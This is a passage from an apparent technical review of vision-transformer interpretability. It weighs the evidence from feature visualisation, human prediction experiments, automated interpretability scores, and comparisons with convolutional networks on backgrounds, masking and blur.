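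The same paper has evidence for the width explanation. Bau and colleagues replaced AlexNet's final layers with a simpler classifier and widened the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels. The new network detected many more concepts at similar accuracy, but widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels did not significantly increase the number of different concepts. However, they counted concepts, and a wider layer has more units that could match each one. The width explanation requires a typical unit to become easier to read, and this result doesn't show that.

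Godfrey and colleagues tested the role of the nonlinearity more directly. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each residual block, with a version without this ReLU and with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no nonlinearity at that point. Rotation reduced the share of interpretable units in the ordinary ResNet-50 but not in the other two.

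The networks without the final nonlinearity also had far fewer interpretable units before any rotation. The two versions of ResNet-50 differ mainly in the ReLU, so comparing them nearly isolates its effect. The comparison suggests that a nonlinearity can make single coordinates more readable without extra width. It is harder to explain why rotation increased the share of interpretable units in ConvNeXt, since rotating a freely rotatable basis should have changed nothing.

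Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether a ReLU fixes the basis in a trained network. They transformed the inputs to a ReLU layer in a small convolutional network, froze everything up to that layer, and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. Accuracy recovered much better after reordering and rescaling the channels than after a random rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also concludes that the basis matters, but that a network doesn't need one particular basis to reach the same accuracy.

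These results make a privileged basis a strong candidate explanation for vision transformers too, but they aren't conclusive. The networks are convolutional, and the main comparisons use a ReLU instead of a GELU. The scores measure agreement with a fixed list of concepts on real photographs, so they don't show whether activation maximisation would produce readable images.

### What the comparison in ViT-B/16 leaves open

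The evidence from Ghiasi and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations, because width and basis change together:

| Place | Numbers per token | Nonlinearity on each number | Free to rotate? | Reported images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values | 768, in heads of 64 | None | Yes, within each head | Unreadable |
| Residual stream | 768 | None | Nearly | Worse with depth |
| Expansion neurons | 3,072 | GELU | No | Readable |

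The only place that gave good images is wide, has fixed axes and is in the feedforward layer, while all the places that gave poor images are narrow, have axes that are free to rotate and are in attention. Testing the attention output or the feedforward output as well would not separate the effect of width from that of fixed axes, since both outputs have 768 numbers and no nonlinearity of their own.

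The tiny version of DeiT is a partial test. Each block has 768 expansion neurons, as many as there are key coordinates in a layer of ViT-B/16, yet some of these neurons gave images that Ghiasi and colleagues counted as successes. This rules out the simplest version of the width explanation, that 768 numbers are always too few, and is what the privileged-basis explanation predicts.

Crowding could still explain the difference. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) reports that the tiny DeiT has 5 million parameters and the base model has 86 million, so the tiny model may represent far fewer features. Its 768 neurons could then be less crowded than the 768 coordinates of a key in the base model. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) confirms that the tiny model's feedforward layers are also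 still four times as wide as its residual stream. If the relevant width of a key is the 64 numbers in one head, the test is even less informative, because 768 neurons is twelve times that width.

Images of the tiny DeiT's own keys would be a useful comparison, as would a random sample of its expansion neurons.

### Experiments that could decide

The easiest experiment is to visualise the same expansion neurons before and after the GELU. Both sets of activations have 3,072 numbers and use the coordinates on which the GELU acts, so both explanations predict similar images. A large difference would point to a third cause, the shape of the objective. Before the GELU, a patch with an activation of −3 subtracts 3 from the sum over patches. After the GELU, it subtracts only about 0.004, so patches that lack the feature barely affect the objective. Keys, queries and values don't pass through a GELU,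 so their negative activations count in full. If this difference mattered, one could apply a GELU to a key's coordinate before summing over patches and see whether its images improved.

Randomly rotating the expansion layer's outputs would test the basis explanation directly. An experimenter would multiply the 3,072 GELU outputs by a random rotation matrix and run activation maximisation on single coordinates of the result. The network needs no retraining, because the rotation affects only what the experimenter measures. Each new coordinate mixes all the neurons, with typical weights of 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. If alignment with neurons matters, most of the readable images should disappear even though the width is unchanged. The rotated coordinates should be about as readable as the neurons if width alone is enough. The result for AlexNet makes it more likely that most of the readable images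 would disappear.

Measuring the effect of width would require training several vision transformers with the same residual stream width but different expansion ratios, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. With a stream of 768 numbers and a ratio of 1, each block has 768 expansion neurons that still pass through a GELU. These neurons should be about as hard to read as keys if 768 numbers are too few for a model of this size, but still much easier if the basis is what matters. Raters would need to judge a random sample from each model, because a wider layer can contain more readable neurons without having a larger share of them. The models' accuracy would also matter, since a narrower network might be readable only because it had learned fewer features. If readability fell as the ratio shrank but stayed well above that of keys at a ratio of 1, both explanations would be partly right.

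## Do people understand feedforward neurons when they are tested?

Ghiasi and colleagues judged their own images, so their claim that expansion neurons are readable needs a test on other people. The closest thing to such a test is a 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. People who saw photographs that activate a unit in a vision transformer's feedforward layers could predict its response to new photographs about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But participants did not see synthetic images of these units, and the experiment did not include keys, queries or values.

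### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

In each trial, a participant saw 18 reference images for one unit, nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Two new photographs appeared between them, and the participant had to pick the one that activates the unit more. Depending on the condition, the reference images were either ImageNet photographs or feature visualisations.

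Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine models: seven convolutional networks, a ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet and a CLIP ViT-B/32. For each model and type of reference image, 63 crowd workers completed 40 trials each, giving 30 answers for each of 84 randomly sampled units. The dataset has 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed checks for attention and speed. With 30 answers, the measured score of a unit whose true score is 80% has a standard error of about 7 points, so model averages are much more reliable than scores for single units.

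The units tested in the two vision transformers came only from feedforward layers, because Ghiasi and colleagues had found those readable. The experiment therefore can't show whether feedforward units are easier to understand than attention units. It also doesn't quite isolate the expansion neurons, because the paper doesn't specify whether the units are expansion neurons, outputs of the feedforward layer, or some of each.

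The paper plots each model's average score but doesn't print the exact values, and gives "about 80%" as the general level with photographs. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports the score as 80% for ViT-B/32 and 83% for ResNet-50. The CLIP ViT-B/32 has no separate printed figure. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, though the vision transformers scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the set.

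In both CLIP models, units in later layers scored clearly higher than units in early ones. The same architectures trained only on ImageNet showed a much weaker trend. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to understand and early ones harder.

### Photographs helped more than synthetic images

Participants did better with photographs than with feature visualisations for all seven convolutional networks. This includes the robust ResNet-50, whose visualisations were significantly more helpful than those of every other model except GoogLeNet.

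The two vision transformers had no synthetic condition because of the objection to the noise step. The 80% for ViT-B/32 is therefore evidence that real photographs reveal what feedforward units respond to, but the experiment did not test whether activation maximisation does so for these models.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all models when participants saw photographs, but for two models at most when they saw synthetic images. People usually couldn't tell whether they had understood a feature visualisation, which is a reason to be careful with any comparison that researchers judge by eye.

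All these scores come from an easy version of the task. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues made 20 trials from the 200 training images that activate it most and the 200 that activate it least. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the strongly activating images were all in the top 0.016%.

A repeat of the experiment on ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50 used less extreme test photographs, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. The reference images stayed at the extremes. With photographs as references, accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. The units people found easiest in the original task were not reliably the ones they still understood in the harder versions.

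The harder task might be unfair if a unit responds to one kind of thing at the extremes and another kind below them. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by plotting the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units, and found a single smooth peak for each, with no separate cluster at the top. They infer that the units should respond to much the same things across their activation range. However, a smooth distribution can still contain photographs of several unrelated subjects. If these did, the units are polysemantic, and the reference images showed only some of what they respond to.

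No one has published the harder versions of the task for a vision transformer. They would be informative because a person could score well on the easy task and still be wrong about most of the photographs for which a neuron matters. Gandelsman and colleagues found that an expansion neuron in CLIP can have a significant effect on up to 2% of images. In a set the size of ImageNet, 2% is about 25,000 photographs, more than a hundred times as many as the easy task uses.

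### Solving the task by elimination

A participant can also get the right answer without knowing what the unit responds to. Suppose the nine weakly activating references all show corn, and one of the new photographs shows corn too. Then the other photograph is probably the right choice.

Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps. They replaced the nine strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs should carry almost no information about what activates the unit. If people had relied only on the strongly activating images, their accuracy would have fallen to 50%.

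| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 46 |
| Trials | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Accuracy with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 58.1–62.0% | 51.3–55.9% |
| Accuracy in the original experiment | 83% | 80% |
| Points above the uninformative baseline | 23 | about 26 |

Relative to these baselines, ViT-B/32 scores higher than ResNet-50, although its raw score is lower. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from this task are not comparable across architectures.

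That conclusion is sound, but the new ranking is also uncertain. If we treat all trials as independent, the 3.4-point difference between the two margins is about 1.8 standard errors, below the usual threshold for significance. The reversal also depends on how the scores are corrected for the baseline. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 could gain 46.4, and each model gained about 57% of its maximum. The safest reading is that people understood the sampled units of the two networks about equally well.

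In the control for feedforward units, elimination put participants only 3.6 points above chance for ViT-B/32, so most of the original 80% must come from the photographs that activate the units strongly.

### An automated score for every unit

Human trials cost too much to cover a whole network. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images are. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test photograph q and a set of reference images E. The plus signs below stand for strong activation and the minus signs for weak activation:

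D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

The difference D is large when each test photograph resembles its own set of references more than the other set. A sigmoid function turns D into the probability of a correct answer, and the average of this probability over 20 trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

The sigmoid has one free parameter, α = 0.16, fitted to human scores for 5% of the units. The printed formula multiplies D by α, but it should presumably divide by α. D can't exceed 4, so multiplying would limit the score to 0.65, yet the reported scores reach 0.99. For example, suppose the strongly activating photograph has a similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, and the weakly activating photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Then D = (0.50 − 0.30) − (0.35 − 0.45) = 0.30, and the sigmoid of 0.30 / 0.16 gives a probability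 of 0.87.

The score agrees well with human scores, with a correlation of 0.98 across models and 0.80 across single units. Even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82 on single units because the number of human answers is limited. To test the score's predictions, Zimmermann and colleagues picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and ran the human experiment on them with 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

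Because the score imitates the human task, it also rewards answers reached by elimination. If the strong references in the example above had a similarity of 0.40 to both test photographs, they would give no information about which to choose, but D would still be 0.15 and the probability of a correct answer would be 0.72. A high score also doesn't require a unit to have learned anything. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour.

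Zimmermann and colleagues computed the score for more than 70 million units in 835 models, using photographs as references. Model averages range from about 0.80 to 0.91. The best units score about 0.95 in every model, so most of the variation between models comes from the worst units, and some models have a distinct group of units that score close to chance. A gallery of good examples, like the one Ghiasi and colleagues published, can't reveal such a group.

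The 2024 paper also compares layers:

| Property of the layer | Result |
|---|---|
| Type | Linear layers score highest, then convolutions, then batch normalisation, then layer normalisation |
| Width | Wider layers tend to score higher, most clearly among linear and convolutional layers |
| Depth | Scores start high, dip in the first fifth of the network, rise steadily, and drop in the last tenth |

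The differences between types are small, though statistically significant because the sample is so large. They do not settle whether feedforward layers are more readable than attention, because Zimmermann and colleagues measured only one of the two in vision transformers. They describe restricting the analysis to the linear layers "in each attention head", which taken literally means the maps that produce queries, keys and values. But the phrase is probably a slip, since they cite their 2023 experiment as the precedent, and that experiment sampled feedforward layers.

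The result for width gives some support to Ghiasi and colleagues' explanation. The correlation between width and score is 0.94 for linear and convolutional layers, but it comes from only five averages, each pooling layers from many models. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that width may be correlated with other properties, such as depth.

Comparing queries, keys, values and expansion neurons in ViT-B/16 with this score would take little more than one pass of the training photographs through the network, and the score has been checked against people. The comparison should leave out the weakly activating references or give them a separate control, so that elimination doesn't favour one kind of unit.

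An exploratory comparison in the same paper found no systematic difference in score between a layer's original units and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE). By contrast, Kim and colleagues' raters found SAE features easier to interpret than raw neurons in every layer. The two measures differ because a rater can call a feature interpretable without having to predict anything from it.

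### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that people cannot solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They applied the tasks to SAE features in six vision transformers. Two were supervised classifiers, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16. The other four were foundation models, which serve as a basis for many tasks: DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP, and SigLIP, which like CLIP learned from captions.

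To choose features that matter to each model, the study used 559 ImageNet photographs and found the three features that contributed most to the model's prediction for each photograph. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features depending on the model. Participants saw a synthetic image of the feature, made with MACO, along with nine photographs that activate it strongly and heatmaps showing where it is active in them.

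In the localisation task, they then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. The score depends on how the activation at that place ranks among all the pixels of the photograph. A place with average activation scores 50, and the most active place scores 100. For example, if 60% of pixels are below the average, a click at the 90th percentile is three quarters of the way from the average to the top, so it scores 87.5.

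In the description task, participants wrote down what they thought the feature was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues used a CLIP model to measure plausibility, which is how well each description matched the image regions that activate the feature (unrelated descriptions score about 0.19). They used a language model to measure agreement, which is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

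After quality checks, the analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives the median scores for localisation, plausibility and agreement. The second localisation column uses the same clicks but heatmaps computed by a different method.

| Model | Localisation | Localisation, other heatmaps | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16, supervised | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
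| ViT-B/16, supervised | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The supervised ViT-B/16 beats all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on localisation, plausibility and agreement. On localisation, it leads DINOv3 and CLIP by more than 6 points with the original heatmaps, but by about 1.5 points with the others. Its lead over DINOv2 and SigLIP is large with either method.

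People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, although these ranked last on localisation and agreement. As with the synthetic images in the 2023 experiment, people's confidence was a poor indicator of how well they understood.

The best predictor of a model's scores was how concentrated its features are within an image (localisation), with a correlation of 0.91 across the six models. Random clicks score lower on small, concentrated features, so guessing would not produce this correlation. For example, if a feature is active in one small area and 80% of pixels are below the average, random clicks score only 35. Six models are still too few to separate the effect of concentration from that of their other differences.

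This study tested only SAE directions in each model's last representation, which are neither single coordinates nor feedforward neurons, so its evidence about feedforward neurons is indirect. Participants also saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so we can't tell from the scores how much the synthetic image contributed.

### Can a readable image mislead?

A person may recognise gravel in a neuron's optimised image and still be wrong about when the neuron is active. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) show that the image can be a poor guide to behaviour. They altered convolutional networks so that the visualisations showed unrelated pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet barely changed.

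Nobody tampered with the vision transformers that Ghiasi and colleagues examined, and there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a trick. Geirhos and colleagues accept that deliberate tampering may rarely be a realistic worry, so they also tested an unaltered Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet).

They started from the network's outputs for whole classes, because there it is known what each unit should detect. If a visualisation of "cat" shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they measured the correlation r between the activations caused by two images, then put the result on a common scale:

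similarity = (r_visualisation − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_same compares photographs of the same class, r_different compares photographs of different classes, and r_visualisation compares a visualisation with photographs of its own class. A perfect visualisation would score 1, and one no closer to its class than photographs of other classes are would score 0.

The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The reply therefore fails here, because this network processes visualisations and photographs in largely different ways before producing the same output, even when nobody has interfered with it.

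The result bears only partly on whether the images are readable. An optimised image has strange colours and repeats its subject, so we would expect it to differ from a photograph in early layers. Geirhos and colleagues allow for this, but point out that the mismatch extends to middle layers thought to detect parts of objects. Even so, a cat visualisation may correctly show ears and fur while also containing much that is never in a photograph. In the 2023 experiment, people did better than chance with GoogLeNet's synthetic images in the easy task, so the images carry some information about its units.

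The test covers class outputs in one convolutional network. For an expansion neuron, one could compare the optimised image layer by layer with the photographs that activate the neuron most. VITAL would have an unfair advantage in this comparison because it builds its images by matching activations in earlier layers.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can guarantee. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for an image x. Ideal feature visualisation provides the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values. They ask how well someone could predict f(x) for a new image from this information alone.

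Guessing the midpoint between a unit's minimum and maximum values limits the error to half the range. According to the theorem, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit f, there is another unit f′ with the same minimum and maximum, reached on the same two images, for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some input. Suppose two neurons both reach their maximum of 10 on the same picture of gravel and their minimum of 0 on the same blank picture. Their visualisations would be identical, even if one responded weakly to everything except gravel and the other responded strongly to half of all photographs.

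One cannot even guarantee a correct answer on whether f's value for a new image will be closer to its maximum or its minimum. Knowing that f is a neural network, or that it was trained in the usual way, doesn't help. A guarantee needs much stronger knowledge, such as that f changes only slowly as the image changes.

These worst-case results cover every possible input, including noise that no camera would record, and every function a network could compute. They don't show that a typical neuron in a trained vision transformer behaves this way. The corresponding experiment is the harder task of 2023, in which people who had seen only the extremes of a unit's activation range did poorly on images at the 99th percentile.

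Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and they recommend always combining it with other evidence, such as real images. Ghiasi and colleagues partly did this for their gravel neuron. They checked what the optimised image suggested against the neuron's activation map on one photograph.

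## What do the results say about vision transformers and convolutional networks?

Ghiasi and colleagues used their images of expansion neurons to look for differences between vision transformers and convolutional networks, then followed up with tests of classification accuracy. They conclude that both kinds of network progress from simple textures to whole objects, but that vision transformers make better use of backgrounds and depend less on fine detail. The images show this progression. The evidence for the two differences comes from accuracy tests on networks that differed in size and almost certainly in training data, so architecture may not be the cause.

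### What the images show

The optimised images for ViT-B/32 progress from edges and textures to parts and then whole objects, as Olah and colleagues found in GoogLeNet. Zhu and Cangelosi found the same order in MobileNet, a small convolutional network, where edges and fine textures give way to honeycombs, grids and spirals, and then to fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. Kim and colleagues labelled features in another vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using photographs rather than optimised images, and those features follow much the same order.

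Two networks can share this order and still compute different things at the same depth. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared whole layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, they calculated how similar its responses to each pair of photographs were, then measured how closely these similarities matched those of another layer. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a vision transformer's. The last third of the transformer's layers were less similar to any of the ResNet's layers.

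Attention explains part of the mismatch. Some heads in the first block attend mainly to nearby patches and others to the whole image. Raghu and colleagues found that the outputs of the short-range heads most resembled those of early ResNet layers, and that the similarity fell steadily as the heads' range grew.

These results are consistent with the images. Rotating a layer's coordinates doesn't change CKA, so CKA compares everything the layers represent, while an optimised image shows one coordinate. Both networks can have neurons for edges in early layers and for objects in later ones, even if their layers differ as a whole.

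The images also show that vision transformers have neurons for backgrounds. One neuron in layer 6 of ViT-B/16 seems to respond to grass and snow together. The photograph that activates it most shows a wolf, and the neuron is highly active on the background but inactive on the patches that contain the wolf. Ghiasi and colleagues write that convolutional networks detect backgrounds too, so they don't treat this as a difference between the two architectures. A single neuron can't show how much the classifier relies on background features.

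They do say that, in their experience, visualisations of vision transformers "consistently" have better backgrounds than those of convolutional networks, and this led them to their accuracy tests. They published no visualisations of convolutional networks, so readers can't check this. A rich background in an optimised image is also weak evidence that the neuron responds to backgrounds, because the summed objective rewards filling every patch with whatever the neuron detects.

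### Are the class images of vision transformers less clear?

Zhu and Cangelosi came to a less favourable view of vision transformers. They made images for class scores instead of inner neurons, using three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. The classes included ladybird, monarch butterfly and pineapple. Images from all four networks showed recognisable signs of the class, such as red and black spots for the ladybird. MobileNet's images repeated many small copies of the object, and ResNet50V2's had sharp outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi judged the images from ViT-B/16 "more abstract and diffuse", without clear boundaries, and attributed this to attention across the whole image.

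The judgement was again by eye, and a diffuse image could also mean that the optimiser had not found a good solution. Zhu and Cangelosi used the same 1,000 steps of Fourier-based search for every network. ViT-B/16 was the only transformer and also by far the largest model, with 86 million parameters against 4.2 to 25.6 million for the others. They acknowledge that optimisation becomes harder as models grow, especially for large vision transformers.

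Their experiments with adversarial examples show that the gradients of the two kinds of network also differ. When they altered photographs to fool ViT-B/16, the changes formed a grid-like or checkerboard pattern, which was absent or much weaker for ResNet50V2. They suggest that the pattern comes from dividing the image into patches. A search that works well for a convolutional network may have to suppress a different kind of noise in a vision transformer.

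Results from other optimisers make this explanation more likely. VITAL and Plug-In Inversion both produced class images from vision transformers, and separate classifiers recognised these images far more often than those from older methods. Plug-In Inversion did this without the real photographs that VITAL uses as references, so attention across the whole image doesn't prevent clear class images, at least in the models tested.

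Convolutional networks might still give clearer images if the method that best suits each network were used. One could test this by running several optimisers on networks of similar size and accuracy, then having a separate classifier, or people who don't know which network made each image, identify the classes.

### Why activation maps stay local

The blackout test by Ghiasi and colleagues showed that expansion neurons stay local in every layer except the last. As they hid more of a neuron's active patches, the remaining activity fell linearly, whether they measured it as the number of patches still above 0.5 or as the sum of their activations. The number is more informative. Suppose a neuron's activation at every patch were an average over the whole photograph, starting at 1.0. Blacking out 30% of the patches would lower every activation to 0.7. The sum would fall to 70%, as it would for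 a local neuron, but every patch would still count as active. A linear fall in the number of active patches is therefore good evidence that the activations are local.

The residual stream helps explain why. Raghu and colleagues used gradients to measure how strongly each pixel influences the vector of the central patch. In the later layers of ViT-B/32, the output of attention draws on the whole image. But each layer only adds its output to the token it received, and after that the central patch again has the strongest influence.

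They also measured the output of the feedforward layers before the addition and found much the same concentration on the central patch. This output is a weighted sum of the expansion neurons, so the measurement supports the result of the blackout test by a different method.

Raghu and colleagues divided the size of the incoming token by the size of what a layer adds to it. In ViT-B/16, the layers add a lot to the patch tokens in the first half of the network and relatively little in the second half, while the CLS token changes little at first and much more later.

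### What happens in the last layer

Ghiasi and colleagues proposed that the last block of ViT-B/16 spreads information about the whole photograph across all tokens, much as a convolutional network averages over all positions before it classifies. They tested this in two ways.

First, the researchers isolated the CLS token by letting patches attend only to one another in the first eleven blocks. Before the last block, they inserted a CLS token computed without any image, so it was the same for every photograph. Anything this token contributed to the classification had to come from the last block.

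The second experiment applied the classifier to each patch token in turn instead of the CLS token, without changing the network or retraining the classifier. The table shows accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. "Top 5" counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores.

| Set-up | Top 1 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| CLS token isolated until the last block | 78.61% | 94.18% |
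| Classifier reads one patch, average over positions | 75.75% | 90.99% |
| Classifier reads one patch, best position | 80.16% | 95.65% |

The first experiment shows that one block is enough to collect most of the information the classifier needs, but the normal network may start collecting it earlier. Raghu and colleagues' measurements suggest that the CLS token changes over much of the second half of the network, and isolating it reduced performance by 5.6 points. Some of that drop may have occurred because the network wasn't trained to run this way.

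The second experiment is strong evidence that patch tokens carry information about the whole photograph by the end of the network, because a single patch of sky or grass would rarely identify the class. Ghiasi and colleagues make the stronger claim that all tokens contain roughly identical information at that point. The experiment doesn't establish this, because accuracy only measures information about the class, and each token could also contain detailed information about its own patch.

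This also explains why activation maps stop being useful in the last layer. The expansion neurons in that layer come after the last attention layer, so their input is tokens that attention has just mixed.

### The disagreement with Raghu and colleagues

Raghu and colleagues concluded that vision transformers preserve spatial information through to the final block. They used CKA to compare individual tokens from that block with patches of the input images. Tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch, and tokens from the edge also resembled other edge patches. A ResNet's final features matched their locations in the image much less closely.

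Raghu and colleagues then trained a new classifier on each token of a ViT-B/32, using ten photographs per class. The patch tokens did poorly. In a version of the model that averages all tokens instead of using a CLS token, single patch tokens did well in the higher layers. They inferred that patch tokens in the standard model stay local, which makes it hard to classify the whole image from one of them.

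Ghiasi and colleagues say their result contrasts starkly with this, but both sets of measurements could be correct. If a patch token contains both the class and details of its own patch, CKA can pick up the details while a good classifier ignores them. Ghiasi and colleagues used the network's own classifier, which was trained on a very large number of photographs. A classifier trained on ten photographs per class may not have learned which of the token's 768 numbers to ignore.

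The models also differed. Raghu and colleagues mostly studied networks trained on JFT-300M, a much larger dataset than ImageNet, and their classifier test used patches of 32 pixels instead of 16.

There is little reason to expect all models to agree on this point, because training does not directly optimise the final patch tokens. The standard classifier reads only the CLS token, so nothing the last block writes to the patch tokens can affect the prediction. The block still changes them because it applies the same weights to every token. Two models could therefore be equally accurate but keep different amounts of local detail in these tokens. Applying both the existing classifier and a ten-photograph classifier to the same tokens in each model would show whether the disagreement comes from the tests or the models.

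### Hiding the object or the background

To test whether the models use backgrounds, Ghiasi and colleagues took ImageNet training photographs with bounding boxes, which are rectangles that people have drawn around the objects. They kept only the boxes for the correct class, then masked either the inside of the boxes to leave the background or the outside to leave the object.

The table gives their top-5 results. The last two columns are normalised, giving accuracy on the masked photographs as a share of accuracy on full ones. ViT-B/16 scored 99.22% on full photographs and 31.59% of that with the object hidden, so the right class was among its top five answers for about 31% of the photographs with the object hidden.

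| Network | Full photograph | Object hidden | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 98.44% | 28.10% | 93.91% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.22% | 31.59% | 95.64% |
| ViT-L/32 | 99.32% | 31.07% | 93.89% |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.57% | 33.69% | 96.18% |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.09% | 15.94% | 86.84% |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.55% | 17.53% | 89.58% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.00% | 18.69% | 89.69% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.85% | 19.68% | 90.74% |

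Every vision transformer did better than every convolutional network in both tests. The top-1 results show the same separation. With the object hidden, the vision transformers kept 15.0 to 19.1% of their accuracy and the convolutional networks 8.2 to 9.7%. (The top-1 table probably has the labels of ResNet-152, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121 mixed up, since it ranks them in a different order from the top-5 table, but this doesn't affect the ranges.)

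The vision transformers made better use of the background than the convolutional networks when only the background was shown, yet their performance fell less when it was removed. If they simply relied more on backgrounds, it should have fallen more. The pattern fits a more general ability to handle incomplete photographs, which is close to Ghiasi and colleagues' own summary.

They also point out that the boxes don't separate object and background perfectly. A box around the wolf still includes some grass and snow, which could help a network that uses backgrounds well. Hiding the object works better, though the masked rectangle still shows the object's approximate size and proportions.

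Using training photographs is a bigger problem. ViT-B/16 had a top-1 accuracy of 92.37% on the full photographs in this test, compared with 84.20% on the validation set, as expected for photographs it had already seen. A network may recognise a background because it has memorised the photograph. ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, so it may have memorised more.

The pretraining data probably differed too. The accuracy of ViT-B/16 suggests that it was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, as was usual for these models. The standard versions of the convolutional networks were trained only on the much smaller ImageNet set of 1,000 classes. A network could easily learn more from the extra data about which backgrounds go with which objects.

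Accuracy on full photographs is a less convincing explanation, because ViT-B/32 scored slightly below ResNet-152 on them but well above it when the object was hidden (28.10% against 19.68%).

### What a masked region does to a convolutional network

The masks could also put convolutional networks at a disadvantage. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in photographs. ResNet-50 increasingly predicted unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which suggests that it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was gone, most of its predictions had little to do with the photograph, even when the missing patches were unimportant.

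The predictions of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, usually stayed the same or changed to a related class. But Jain and colleagues removed its patch tokens instead of blacking out the patches, so its input contained no black squares. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels and can't skip regions this way. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives the same reason for discarding tokens when testing what a vision transformer relies on.

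When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random, it handled missing regions much better, so its original weakness came largely from its training. If Ghiasi and colleagues filled their masks with black, as they did in their patch test, some of the gap may come from how ResNets react to black areas rather than how they use backgrounds. The size of this effect is uncertain, because one large rectangle may disturb a network less than many small squares.

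A related experiment shows how much training can matter. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) pasted four textured patches onto photographs to mislead the networks, covering at most 10% of each image. The vision transformer DeiT-S classified 47.7% correctly, compared with 19.7% for the convolutional network ResNet-50. But DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which replaces part of a training image with a piece of another. ResNet-50 reached 49.1% when it also trained with CutMix, which eliminated the transformer's apparent advantage.

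### Removing fine detail

To support their claim about texture, Ghiasi and colleagues applied a low-pass filter to ImageNet photographs, which blurs them by removing abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. As they removed more detail, the accuracy of ResNets fell sharply, while vision transformers were "seemingly resilient". They present the result only as a graph.

The filter doesn't isolate texture, because it also softens the outlines of objects and leaves coarse textures, such as a zebra's stripes, largely intact. The result shows that these vision transformers tolerate blur better than these ResNets, but the difference could again come from size or training data.

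A network that needs little fine detail can still produce high-frequency noise when one maximises its keys or queries, because the two tests measure different things. The network can classify a blurred photograph correctly and also respond strongly to fine patterns that never occur in photographs.

Cue-conflict images separate texture from shape more directly. Each combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and the network's classification shows which it relies on. Results also differ among vision transformers. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that models with 32-pixel patches identified the shape more often than models with 16-pixel patches, possibly because a larger patch preserves more of an object's shape.

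### Comparisons with matched training

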